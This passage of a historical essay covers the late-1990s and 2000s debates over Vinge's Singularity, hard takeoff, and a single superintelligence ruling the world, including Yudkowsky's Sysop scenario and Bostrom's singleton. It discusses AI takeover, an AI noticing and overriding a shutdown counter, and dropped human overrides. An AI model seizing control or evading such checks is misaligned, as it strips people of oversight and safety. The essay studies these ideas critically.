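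If Vinge was right, More's comparison with business computers fails. Firms were slow to gain from computers partly because people had to work out how to reorganise around them, and a superintelligence might do that itself or start again somewhere else. But Vinge gave no example of an infrastructure that had appeared that quickly. More had already allowed that physical changes could happen quickly if advanced nanotechnology and robotics existed before the superintelligence.

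Bostrom thought it an open question whether superintelligence or nanotechnology would come first. Nanotechnology would make powerful hardware easy to build, and he suspected that someone would then create superintelligence fairly soon, perhaps within a few years. But nanotechnology alone would not bring a Singularity, because designing complex machines to make with it would be a huge task. Vinge agreed, and expected overall progress to level off in that case. Superintelligence without nanotechnology might still bring a Singularity of a sort. Important features of the world might change radically in a very short time, especially if those features include thought and experience, though the Earth would not become a giant computer in a few days. So someone could accept all of More's points about factories and companies and still expect minds to change suddenly.

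Hanson's second objection was that greater intelligence, or a faster clock, makes certain kinds of work cheaper and so raises output, but doesn't necessarily make the economy keep growing faster. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year can suddenly become 50 per cent larger and then go back to growing by 3 per cent a year. For a runaway, each gain in intelligence has to raise the rate of growth, not just the level of output.

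Hanson admitted that there were reasons to think larger economies grow faster, so that a jump in size would also raise the growth rate. But this effect would have been at work for thousands of years, so he saw no reason to expect more acceleration than history already showed. He also expected spurts of growth once people could copy workers instead of raising them. This conceded more than he suggested, because growth has always depended on people who take about twenty years to raise, and in his own model of machine intelligence from the same year, the economy doubled in months. Sandberg later reviewed such models and concluded that extremely rapid growth is likely if people can copy mental capital, as they could with AIs or uploads. Hanson's case is therefore strong against a transition in days but much weaker against one in a few years.

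On the list, Hanson tried to narrow the dispute to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines and an unimaginable world might appear after a billion years of progress, but Vinge was fitting the same change into a few years. The only argument Hanson could find for this timing was the 1993 analogy between mental simulation and natural selection, which he took to mean that faster processors make progress faster. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on progress.

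In the selected posts by Finney and colleagues, Finney replied that computers could also make simulations larger and more detailed than a human mind can. His example was the chess machine Deep Blue, which could look at billions of positions. He thought there might be a threshold, and that the total power of computers was still too small compared with that of human brains to matter. Once that power was thousands or millions of times greater, problem-solving might increase by a similar factor. Laboratories might then produce ideas faster than society could absorb them, with some people racing ahead while others hung back. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. He added that even if total computing power did set the pace, the economy would double about every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

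Finney's threshold deals with Hanson's point about computers, but it also means progress up to 1998 can't be evidence for Vinge's Singularity. And chess is about the easiest case for simulation, because the program knows all the rules.

Chislenko argued that the future looked explosive because people find whatever is about to peak exciting and pay most attention to it. They worried about population while it was exploding, and when its growth slowed they plotted energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history seemed to have been leading up to that one curve. He called extending a trend without analysing its causes a mental exercise, and recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

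Vinge accepted the general point but thought hardware was a special case, because there was a plausible connection between powerful computation and superhuman intelligence. This is a fair reply. The habit Chislenko described would make people excited about computers whether or not the excitement was justified, so it is a reason to distrust the excitement but not evidence that the hardware curve will flatten. Still, the earlier curves show that a steep curve is weak evidence of continued growth. Population growth, for example, fitted a hyperbolic law for a time and then slowed.

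Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought the word "singularity" was partly to blame. He said that most growth follows an S-shaped curve, but the word encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a vertical step, and he proposed replacing it with "transcendence". Vinge agreed that the suggestion of infinity was the greatest weakness of his term, but he kept the term and was still correcting that impression in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005).

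### The goldfish

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. He was surprised that the commenters attacked this claim more often than any other.

Hanson disputed the idea that minds fall on a single scale, each unable to understand those well above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to lack abstract thought, whereas people have it, along with language that can express almost any claim and sciences that study minds in general. He pointed out that even some very stupid computer programs can take in nearly anything explained in enough detail, and that groups of people manage systems too complex for any one member. He saw the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead rather than a wall.

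Damien Sullivan went further. He thought people could in effect act as universal computers, so a superhuman mind would differ from a human one the way a computer with more memory and a faster chip differs from an older model. Some ideas might be too big for a human brain to hold, but people could follow any idea given enough time. However, an explanation that takes a thousand years to follow doesn't help someone who has to decide within days, and Sullivan accepted that beings who thought a thousand times faster might swamp everyone else.

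Finney, by contrast, accepted the comparison with lower animals and argued from it that people might predict some simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. Insects understand nothing, but they behave as though they had a rough model of the world that includes people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive by living with humans.

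This is the more cautious argument, and it doesn't depend on a theory of what minds can grasp, but it isn't very comforting. Natural selection gave insects those habits over a very long time, as countless insects that behaved differently died, and a butterfly's instincts still don't prepare it for a new pesticide. People meeting a superhuman mind for the first time would have had no such chance to adapt.

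Other commenters looked for specific things they could predict. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would send colonies into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economics should explain some of their behaviour, and knowing the values of whoever was in charge might reveal much more. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, pointed out that a prediction need not be certain. Nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 presidential election, but the evidence made it very likely. He also thought that science could identify limits on what any mind could do. Faster-than-light signals appear to be impossible, and computer scientists have proved that no efficient method exists for certain problems, even on a quantum computer.

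Sandberg complained that too many discussions ended when someone said that nobody could predict anything about the world after the Singularity, just as a believer might end one by appealing to the will of God. He thought the claim also made people feel helpless. Hanson quoted him and added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse that world. He asked Vinge to rebuke them in turn. A member of the list had raised the same problem in a September 1997 post and suggested calling the point where prediction fails "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosive change itself.

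Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody can tell which present actions would help it go well. Anyone who urges people to prepare for the Singularity therefore assumes that some prediction is possible.

Vinge conceded most of this. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and settled for the milder claim that a superhuman world would be less knowable than anything before it. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He reasoned that people are conscious of only a small part of what their minds do, and that the same could be true of a superhuman. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person, with a vast unconscious organisation supplying it with extraordinarily good intuitions. He did not rebuke his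 fans, but he said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans and that, with a soft takeoff, doing so would be "a matter of life and death".

On 7 September Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". But Vinge kept the word "singularity" rather than switch to "horizon". He agreed that someone who became superhuman would see a horizon that always receded as they advanced, though he thought the word suggested the kind of change that people had coped with before and implied that they would still be themselves afterwards. He gave the example of an embryo that grows into a child. The child in a sense contains the embryo, but he didn't think it natural to say that the embryo had merely seen further.

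The concession on unknowability didn't last either. In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said he probably believed more strongly than most people that nobody could see past the Singularity. He still used the comparison with a goldfish, which could not have understood what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

### An old hope in a new form

David Brin, another science fiction writer, placed the Singularity in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence. For most of history these hopes were spiritual, but in the twentieth century people attached them to Marxism, Freud, eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter, colonies in space and, most recently, encrypted messages on the Internet. Such hopes often came with contempt for existing society, which, he noted, is often unkind to bright philosophers and nerds.

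Brin then said that he believed in the Singularity too. He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity was doomed without a rapid growth in wisdom, and he called the alternative "simply too awful to accept". This is a reason to want a Singularity, but it isn't evidence that one is coming, so Brin's belief is a good example of the tradition he had just described.

Max More also thought the Singularity was attractive, because it combined the ultimate in technological excitement with the essence of Christian hopes for the end of the world. He considered this attraction a reason to examine the idea critically, not proof that it was false.

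In his comment in the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky called the last stage of the Singularity the "Techno-Rapture" and the "Final Dawn", and wrote that every intelligent race in the cosmos goes through it unless the race destroys itself first. He said he would side with the Singularity if he had to choose between it and humanity.

Vinge was unusually open about his own motives, telling Brin he suspected that he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. He felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment, and said this should make him very careful in judging it. He noticed that Yudkowsky had called the Singularity both good and inevitable, and that many of the most successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true. But he added that such claims are sometimes true. He was right, so the resemblance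 to religion can't show whether Yudkowsky's claims were true or false.

### What Vinge feared and what he would bet on

Vinge told More that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. According to Hanson, Vinge had elsewhere described a soft takeoff as taking about a century, which is longer than later writers meant by the term.

His clearest fear was a hard takeoff during an arms race. He described two nations with secret military programs to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good, and each spying on the other with better and better technology. The race speeds up until, in a few final hours, both sides take enormous risks. He thought this could be "a real extinction event", and one of the few disasters that would be truly deadly.

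This story gives a better reason to expect a Singularity within hours than Vinge's 1993 paper, in which he asked what would happen in a day or two without explaining why it should be so soon. In the story, the rivals hurry because each believes that coming second means defeat. But they can finish in hours only if the technology allows it, which was the point in dispute.

In a message to the list he divided the possibilities into no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. Then he ranked some more specific ones, as of 15 September 1998, from most to least likely:

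1. A very hard takeoff, in a system made up of a great many small connected processors.
2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually become something like a single organism.

Vinge called betting on this "really foolish" and gave no probabilities, so he may have thought the first item much less likely than not. Five years earlier he had thought amplification very likely the easiest road to superhuman intelligence, but now he ranked it third. He still thought it might develop slowly, but added that it could be explosive once it arrived. He described the Metaman route as probably very gentle, and recalled an audience member in 1982 who said that this version had happened centuries ago.

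The first two items look like opposites, but both depend on whether people could learn to coordinate networks of small processors. Vinge had been impressed by how these networks were developing, but he thought they might prove impossible to coordinate. He expected a very hard takeoff if people learned to manage that complexity and no takeoff if they never did, which left little room for the slow, manageable change he was hoping for.

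### Hanson's complaint

Hanson had chosen Vinge's version of the Singularity so that everyone would discuss the same thing. He told Yudkowsky on 11 September that he wanted to avoid the "elephant that becomes all things to all people". He had hoped that Vinge would elaborate on his claims and defend them. If Vinge did not, Hanson would settle for general agreement that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis.

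Hanson gave up when Vinge's ranking reached the list on 16 September. He wrote that he had wrongly assumed Vinge had a specific concept in mind, and that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". According to Hanson, Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast things would then change, but these were not part of the concept, and Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

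Yudkowsky thought Hanson was asking the wrong question, and wrote that he was interested in Earth's Singularity, about which there were facts to discuss, and not in what Vinge thought. In another reply, he argued that the debate was either about how a specific AI would behave or a matter of "battling analogies", which nobody could ever resolve. That is a fair description of the goldfish and butterfly analogies. But the AI he wanted to discuss was his own design, which nobody had built, so his opponents had nothing to test.

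A commenter named Mitchell Porter made the more practical suggestion that people build models that specified how hard it is to increase intelligence and what resources a mind has for the task, and then work out what followed. He warned that the results would be no better than the assumptions. On the last day of the discussion he announced that he had settled several open questions by flipping a coin. Two months later Chislenko still called the Singularity highly controversial, including its definition.

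Hanson's complaint is too harsh on the question of whether superhuman minds would come, because Vinge made predictions that someone could check. He had given dates in 1993, and in his replies he named signs he expected to see: biological methods in software, lasting technological unemployment rather than jobs moving between industries, and research groups that were no longer short of scientists and engineers.

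Hanson was right that Vinge had not made the case for a sudden transition. Vinge offered one analogy and a ranking without numbers, and never said how much faster progress would be for a given increase in the speed or quality of thought. Without such an estimate, his argument gives no reason to expect a transition in days rather than decades. He had also warned that his conjectures were not consistent with one another, as is natural with scenarios. Scenarios may be a sensible way to prepare for several futures, but Vinge's gave Hanson no definite claim to refute. Hanson's own examples all came from economies run by human beings, so they could not show that the transition would be slow.

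## The idea that one superintelligence would set the rules

Some participants in the 1998 debate also argued about who would be in charge once superhuman minds existed. Several expected a single superintelligence to set the rules for everyone else, but they didn't all mean the same thing by that.

The idea that one superintelligence would set the rules can be a political claim or a physical one. In the political version, the superintelligence would govern people much as a state does, by making rules and punishing those who break them. In the physical version, it would control matter so completely that nobody could break its rules, just as nobody can walk through a wall. Good's single oracle, answerable to the United Nations, would have had political power at most. A superintelligence could also have physical control without governing, since one that had rebuilt the solar system might ignore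 what people did there.

### Powers and Zones

Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) contains both kinds of control. He divides the galaxy into Zones that allow different amounts of intelligence. In the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, nothing travels faster than light and no machine becomes superhuman. Civilisations further out, in the Beyond, have faster ships and cleverer machines. The Powers, whose minds are far superior to any human's, live further out still. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) relayed a suggestion to reserve the word "Power" for minds with billions or trillions of times the computing power of Earth's whole population.

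Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* has many superintelligences, called Powers, and no single one rules the galaxy. One of them, the Blight, conquers whole civilisations and uses their people as its instruments. This is an extreme form of political rule, but the people it attacks can still flee and fight.

The Zones are closer to physical control. In his 1998 reply to Michael Nielsen, Vinge suggested that people might take a superhuman creation for a force of nature rather than recognise it as an intelligence, and he gave the Zones as an example. Whoever made them would have limited what everyone else can think and build, without giving any orders.

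In the list posts by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan compared the Zones to rich and poor countries. Engineers low in the Beyond may understand a machine from higher up but be unable to make it, because local conditions don't allow the necessary organisation. He thought poor countries had the same problem because they lacked literacy, trust and reliable contracts. He also thought companies were already superhuman, since no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747. If he was right, superhuman organisations had long been setting many of the conditions of human life, without any single mind in charge.

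### Yudkowsky's first allegiance

In his comment for the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky explained why he put the Singularity before humanity. He couldn't work out the ultimate good himself, so he thought it sensible to create minds that could. He argued that superintelligent minds would be better at discovering the good, more likely to be motivated by it, and better able to bring it about. They would also think of any sound argument against wiping out humanity. If they killed someone anyway, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim, if made equally intelligent, would agree.

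This requires that there be moral truths a mind can discover, and that a mind that discovers them will act on them. People often know what is right and don't do it, so the second assumption needs a separate argument. Yudkowsky considered that the first might be false. He wrote that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality were arbitrary and depended on the observer, but he still chose to give rational goals precedence over arbitrary ones.

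The same reasoning led him to oppose giving an AI fixed goals. An order to serve humans fails if the machine comes to count robots as humans, or extermination as service. He wanted an AI whose goals rested only on logic. If its reasoning went wrong, he expected its goals to collapse and the AI to stop acting, whereas a machine with imposed goals would keep acting.

In the same comment, he also thought that even the large-scale laws of physics would lose their present role after the Singularity. A basketball in flight, he wrote, uses septillions of particles to do one simple piece of mathematics. A superintelligence would replace it with a simulated basketball and use the spare matter for computing. The superintelligence would also choose the laws of motion for anyone living in such a simulation.

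### Bostrom's park benches

Bostrom's forecasts in the same debate relied on knowing the values of whoever was in charge. He thought a superintelligence would have the values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and he rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being must revolt and pursue some worthier goal. He thought a superintelligence might see its sole purpose as turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and found it implausible only that anyone would choose to build one like that.

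He concluded that the future might contain a fairly small number of "tracks", each leading to a world arranged to contain as much as possible of whatever its rulers valued. Once on a track, events would follow it to the end. Matter throughout colonised space would gradually, or perhaps very quickly, take the shape that best served the winning value. This is physical control on a larger scale than the Zones, and it needs no government because a ruler who arranges all the matter doesn't need anyone to obey rules.

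If a mind can be brilliant and care only about park benches, as in Bostrom's example, then making it more intelligent won't make it good, contrary to Yudkowsky's argument. Bostrom didn't prove that such a mind is possible, but he shifted the burden of proof, because Yudkowsky hadn't explained how intelligence would replace one goal with another.

Bostrom was less worried about mistakes than he would later be. He treated unintended values as a possible accident and argued mostly about the case where the makers succeed in instilling the values they intend. He also assumed that one set of values would prevail, although he allowed that there could be several independent agents and only suspected that there might be none.

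He later used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. The term covers any kind of political unity, whether or not the agency is good or controls physical matter.

### The Sysop

Yudkowsky combined the political and physical claims in what he called the Sysop Scenario. A sysop, or system operator, is the person who runs a shared computer system and decides what its users may do. The earliest known description of the scenario is in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a message he sent to the Extropians list on 12 March 2000. He used the phrase "Sysop Mind" without explaining it and mentioned a long exchange some months before, so the idea may be a little older.

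Yudkowsky was writing to a member who called himself D. den Otter and wanted a group of people to upload themselves at the same time, so that none of them would have a head start. Yudkowsky proposed building an AI first. He still thought nobody could force a sufficiently advanced mind to do anything, but he argued that if such minds don't all arrive at the same ultimate goal, one might carry out its original instructions for lack of anything better to do. Those instructions could include letting den Otter upload and improve himself, and stopping the resulting "OtterMind" from harming anyone else.

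To do that, the Sysop would have to stay more intelligent than the OtterMind and have either stronger physical defences or control over the OtterMind's access to the outside world. Yudkowsky preferred controlling access. The OtterMind would act on reality only by sending requests to the Sysop, as a program opens a file through an operating system. He doubted that this would feel restrictive, because the Sysop would grant any request that didn't conflict with its own goals.

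*Creating Friendly AI* describes the scenario in more detail. After a hard takeoff, a friendly AI would develop nanotechnology, turn itself into a Sysop and spread tiny machines across the Earth. It would then offer everyone alive a choice between staying on Earth and uploading with a six-billionth share of the solar system. The rules would look roughly like this:

| The Sysop would allow | The Sysop would block |
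| --- | --- |
| Becoming superintelligent | Uploading or upgrading someone against their will |
| Doing almost anything with one's own matter | Turning it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house |
| Forming a community with its own rules | Creating people there in order to torture them |
| Staying on Earth as an ordinary human | Taking more than one's share of the solar system |

Someone who tried to build the laser would get an "illegal operation" message, and the matter would not respond. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy. He also saw that people could make themselves poor within seconds by copying themselves, and suggested that anyone creating a new citizen should first have to give it enough computing power to live on.

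The Sysop would need no courts or police because it would make crime impossible. In December 2001, one contributor to the list defended the idea in a thread called "The Politics of Dancing", arguing that a superintelligence with no wish to boss people around could be as solid and impartial a safeguard as physical law. Unlike physical law, however, this safeguard would depend on the superintelligence's motives, which could change.

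### Why have a ruler at all?

Yudkowsky defended the Sysop as a peace treaty. He imagined a thousand uploaded people, each wanting to be safe from the rest. If attack is easier than defence, they will fight until one is left. Yet owning the whole solar system would not be a thousand times as much fun as owning a thousandth of it. In his second message, Yudkowsky concluded that they would do better to create a Sysop, a neutral program that divides the resources and keeps the peace. Thomas Hobbes had made a similar case for an all-powerful human sovereign in the seventeenth century.

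By 2001 he also had an argument for the case where defence is easier than attack. He took it from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. If nobody can break into a polis, nobody can rescue the victims when its rulers create trillions of people to torture. If attack is easier, the danger is that each new AI might attack all the others, and sooner or later one will.

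The card argument is persuasive if the draws are independent and one bad card is fatal. If each new AI had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among a hundred would be 63 per cent. But the existing AIs might be able to work together to stop a newcomer. Giving everything to the first AI also makes the outcome depend on a single draw, with nobody left to correct a bad result. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on being able to choose the first AI much more carefully than later people would choose theirs.

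Yudkowsky thought humans could not set the rules themselves. In September 2000, when the list discussed a human-controlled operating system for matter, he objected that this was too much power for any group of people, including all of humanity. He wrote that even benevolent people were not clever enough, and that since programmers could not make ordinary web software secure, somebody would soon break into software that ran the solar system.

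### How the Extropians answered

Several of the libertarians on the list disliked the Sysop. In his reply to Yudkowsky, den Otter wrote that being completely at someone's mercy is never a good idea, and asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He argued that people on the list would be outraged if a government proposed to put a chip in everyone to correct their behaviour before they could hurt each other. He didn't see why greater intelligence should make the same arrangement acceptable.

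Yudkowsky answered that people object to such governments because evolution made human beings corruptible and their record is terrible. He argued that an AI would be no more likely to become corrupt than a robot to lust after human women. On monitoring, he had considered giving the programmers an override, but thought the public anxiety it caused would do more harm than the override prevented. Without one, the programmers would have to get the AI right the first time.

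This addresses one reason for distrusting rulers, the inherited human taste for power. But a machine can also do harm because its makers described its goals wrongly or because of an ordinary bug, such as the "simple glitch" den Otter had mentioned. Yudkowsky replied that if the Sysop didn't turn on people within the first few hours, they would be safe forever. He gave no argument for this beyond his trust in the engineering.

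Den Otter had also noticed an inconsistency. Yudkowsky believed that only a superintelligence could discover true morality, yet he wanted to give the Sysop rules against harming people, as if he already knew what was right. Yudkowsky said the rules were only suggestions, a pleasant default in case the machine found nothing better. So at this stage, the Sysop would protect human beings unless it discovered an objective morality that required their deaths.

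Both men thought building such a mind was a gamble. In a message that den Otter quoted on 18 March, Yudkowsky accepted a significant chance that AIs would wipe people out, but said that nobody could avoid facing that risk, and that facing it sooner left less time for something else to kill them first. Den Otter would accept a temporary Sysop in an emergency, one that would bring everyone to about the same level and then shut itself down. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI with Sysop instructions was a realistic possibility before 2015 but that uploading a thousand people at once was not, and neither happened by then.

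Another member, who posted as sayke, called the arrangement a theocracy and doubted it would be stable. He thought that words like "dumb" lose their meaning for people without control over their own lives. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has such control, since nobody controls their own neurons. That is true, but people could still resent an official who controlled their neurons.

In September 2000, Eugene Leitl asked how much of the available resources the Sysop would use and how far ahead it could predict (Leitl 2000, *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*). He was sick of hearing how wonderful it would be and wanted evidence. Because complex systems are often impossible to forecast for long, he doubted that it could tell which present acts would cause harm later. A Sysop would need little foresight to block an assault as it begins, and all of Yudkowsky's examples are of this kind. It would need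 a great deal more to prevent every slow or indirect harm.

Sandberg compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot. He argued that such rulers fail because they need accurate information about everybody's preferences, which no human ruler can have. In August 2001 he added that as the Sysop's subjects became more complex, it would have to limit their growth or spend most of its resources watching them. He also thought it dangerous to call the scenario the only realistic alternative to global death. This claim assumed that some technologies are instantly and thoroughly devastating, and that the only way to handle them is to let as few beings as possible use them. He thought both assumptions were debatable. He also worried that opponents would accuse transhumanists of wanting a computer to rule the world.

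His point about information is the one economists make against central planning. It is weaker here, because the Sysop would not decide what people should want or make. But it would have to recognise coercion and consent, and people disagree about both. One person may consider a contract voluntary while another considers it exploitation, and somebody would have to settle such disagreements for the whole solar system.

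One reply to Sandberg pointed out that the scenario would happen only if a friendly AI decided it was best, and that the AI could later change its mind. Jim Fehlinger had worried in March that over an eternity the Sysop might change in some unforeseen way and need correcting. He wondered if its makers might program it to stop, or even destroy itself, once its clients had developed far enough. Yudkowsky objected to the word "program", because a Sysop would be a friendly superintelligence that had chosen the role. This makes the arrangement more flexible, but the people under it still cannot end it.

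### From objective morality to human wishes

*Creating Friendly AI* left the AI, rather than a programmer, to decide whether a Sysop or many independent civilisations would be better. Yudkowsky listed possible findings that would count against a Sysop, such as that relying on a single system would be unsafe.

By then he had also given up the foundation of his 1998 argument. He told readers of his earlier work that he no longer proposed to base a friendly AI on objective morality. Instead, the AI would start from the principles people use to choose between moral beliefs, such as consistency and freedom from bias, and use each principle to correct the others. He wanted the AI to understand what its programmers meant, even where they had described it badly, and to improve on it.

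His view of what could go wrong had changed even more, and he no longer expected intelligence alone to bring about good. In 1998 he trusted that if superintelligent minds exterminated humanity, they would have good reasons. In 2001 he wrote that an unfriendly superintelligence loose on the Internet would be a total loss for humanity, and that one locked in a basement with only a text terminal probably would be too.

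He therefore wanted programmers to have some warning of a hard takeoff. If a self-improving program normally made 1,000 improvements a day, a counter could stop it from making more once it reached 50,000 in a day and call the programmers. If the count still reached 51,000, the program would save its state and shut down. He thought this would work only until the AI could notice the mechanism and decide whether it made sense. He called it a makeshift, because a program might also improve dramatically through a few excellent changes that would barely raise the count.

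In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would estimate what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Programmers would no longer write the rules about consent. People's extrapolated wishes would determine whether there was a Sysop or many independent societies.

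He now thought that choosing something nice for the AI to do was only moderately difficult. It was harder to find any specification that would not accidentally wipe out the human species. An AI that learned to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces. This outcome resembles Bostrom's park benches, except that nobody would have chosen it. Bostrom had found it hard to imagine why someone would build such a machine, but people could do so while trying to build something else.

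The proposal answers den Otter's complaint that a programmer was imposing his own morality, but it raises two new difficulties. People's wishes might not converge, however much they learned, which would leave the AI with little to do. It is also hard to check a claim about what people would want if they were wiser, because the people checking it are not yet wiser. A single process would still rule on everyone's behalf, following humanity's idealised wishes instead of the Singularity's.

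The reversal later went further. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported an online debate that January between Yudkowsky, More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the Extropians list, and described Yudkowsky as a former evangelist for superintelligence who had radically changed his mind.

### Would it want to rule, and could it?

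Nielsen had questioned in 1998 whether a superintelligence would want to take control. He defined a dominant AI as one that seizes control of every area where humans care about being dominant, and thought it far from certain that a superintelligence would become one. Highly intelligent people don't always seek power; the physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. People and bacteria can each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the measure, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. A superintelligence might likewise occupy a niche that people don't use and leave them in charge of theirs.

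Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but he added that second- and third-rate superhumans might remain in humanity's part of the universe. Even a superhuman that wanted no power over people could be a problem if it wanted the same sunlight or metal as they did. Bacteria also do well partly because people cannot get rid of them, while large animals that need the same land as people have done much worse.

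Sandberg asked what it would take for anyone to rule by technology. He called a technology dominant if its first owner gains practically unlimited power over everyone else, and gave four conditions:

- No other technology can stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing something similar.
- The owner can detect such attempts.
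- The owner is clearly willing to use it, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

The United States had nuclear weapons first but could not control their development worldwide, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Sandberg expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to emerge in the same way, from earlier research, with competing groups and prototypes. He also thought a small group would struggle to get far ahead in everything, because advanced projects need specialists from many fields. In his view, the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely would be somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy.

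The last point applies strongly to a human group but less to an AI that can learn many specialities and copy itself. The nuclear example is limited in a similar way, because four years of monopoly did not make American physicists think faster, so the lead did not widen on its own. Sandberg's conditions still apply, but a self-improving machine might meet some of them more easily than the bomb did.

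Chislenko was concerned more with what people should try to build than with what would happen. He wanted a "free-market Society of Mind", after Minsky's theory that a mind consists of many simple agents. In this society, different minds would pursue different goals and coordinate without coercion. He contrasted it with a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", and urged people to study contracts, game theory and systems of many agents before it was too late to influence the outcome. His proposal shows that an Extropian could expect minds far more intelligent than humans without wanting any of them to rule, though it is not evidence that such a society would be stable.

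### How a lead grows

The best argument for a single ruler comes from the hard takeoff. If progress merely continues at a steady exponential rate, a small lead stays small. With a doubling every two years, a project one month ahead of its rival is always about 3 per cent better. But suppose both projects follow the curve of Yudkowsky's four-year sum, and the rival starts one month later:

| Leader's speed, compared with a human researcher | Rival's speed at that moment | Leader's advantage |
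| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.9 | 4 per cent |
| 8 | 6.9 | 17 per cent |
| 64 | 27 | 2.3 times |
| 1,000 | 46 | 22 times |
| 1 million | 48 | 21,000 times |

The two projects are nearly equal for more than three years, and then the leader pulls away within weeks. The rival has reached no more than 48 when the leader's curve goes to infinity. On this curve, a one-day lead would also become overwhelming, but later. The argument works even if both projects have peaceful intentions, because the leader can gain this advantage without planning a conquest.

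The idea has the same weaknesses as the sum. If the doublings get hard enough to keep growth exponential, the lead stays at 3 per cent. If there is a limit on speed, the rival can catch up unless the leader has already stopped it. The table's figures also hold only if the projects share nothing, but a rival might copy published ideas, hire away staff or steal the program.

To set the rules, a superintelligence would also have to turn its advantage in thinking into physical power. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a mind able to solve protein folding could develop nanotechnology about as fast as commercial laboratories could turn its designs into DNA and then proteins. Programs have since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins, but no such nanotechnology has followed. Prediction alone was evidently not enough, though a superintelligence might do much better. Without a shortcut of this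 kind, the leading superintelligence might think a thousand times faster than its rivals and still depend on power stations and factories that others control.

A hard takeoff makes a single ruler more likely but does not guarantee one, and a single ruler is also possible without it. If capabilities doubled every three months for several years, a government with a steady one-year lead would have sixteen times the capabilities of its rivals and might use that advantage to disarm them. Countries could also form a world government by treaty over a century.

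### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom gave the inference its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is enough for complete world domination. If it uses the advantage to suppress competitors, the result is a singleton. He thought a takeoff lasting hours, days or weeks would probably involve only one project, because two would be unlikely to start so close together. A takeoff lasting many years would more likely involve several.

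Bostrom also returned to the American nuclear monopoly. The United States did not use it to impose a world government, but he doubted that this restraint helps predict how a machine would behave. People hold back because they have mixed goals, fear the risks and care about harm to others. A machine whose goal was to maximise something might have none of those reasons. This answers only the last of Sandberg's four conditions, the willingness to use the advantage.

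Hanson had already criticised the expectation of one winner in the exchange that he, Yudkowsky and colleagues later published as a book. In the chapter "Total Tech Wars", he warned that people who see a new technology as a fight for total victory will stop cooperating and treat every rival as an enemy. Their belief could then bring about the race they expect. This is a reason to be careful with the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

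A more recent objection is that rival states would sabotage any project that came close to giving one state a monopoly on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that such a monopoly would threaten the other states' survival, so they would respond with cyberattacks or, if necessary, attacks on data centres. The paper compares the resulting standoff to nuclear deterrence. This deterrence requires rivals to see the breakthrough coming and have time to act. They might, if the breakthrough needs enormous data centres and takes months. If the leader can go from roughly human ability to vastly superhuman ability in a day, on machines it already has, sabotage would come too late.

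## From the Singularity to the intelligence explosion, 2000 to 2014

*Superintelligence* is about the event Vinge had called the "Singularity", but Bostrom avoided that word in the book. He complained that people used it in too many senses and that it had acquired an almost millenarian aura. He preferred Good's term, "intelligence explosion". Other writers had switched to it in the previous decade, partly because "Singularity" had become popular with a different meaning.

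### Kurzweil's smooth curve

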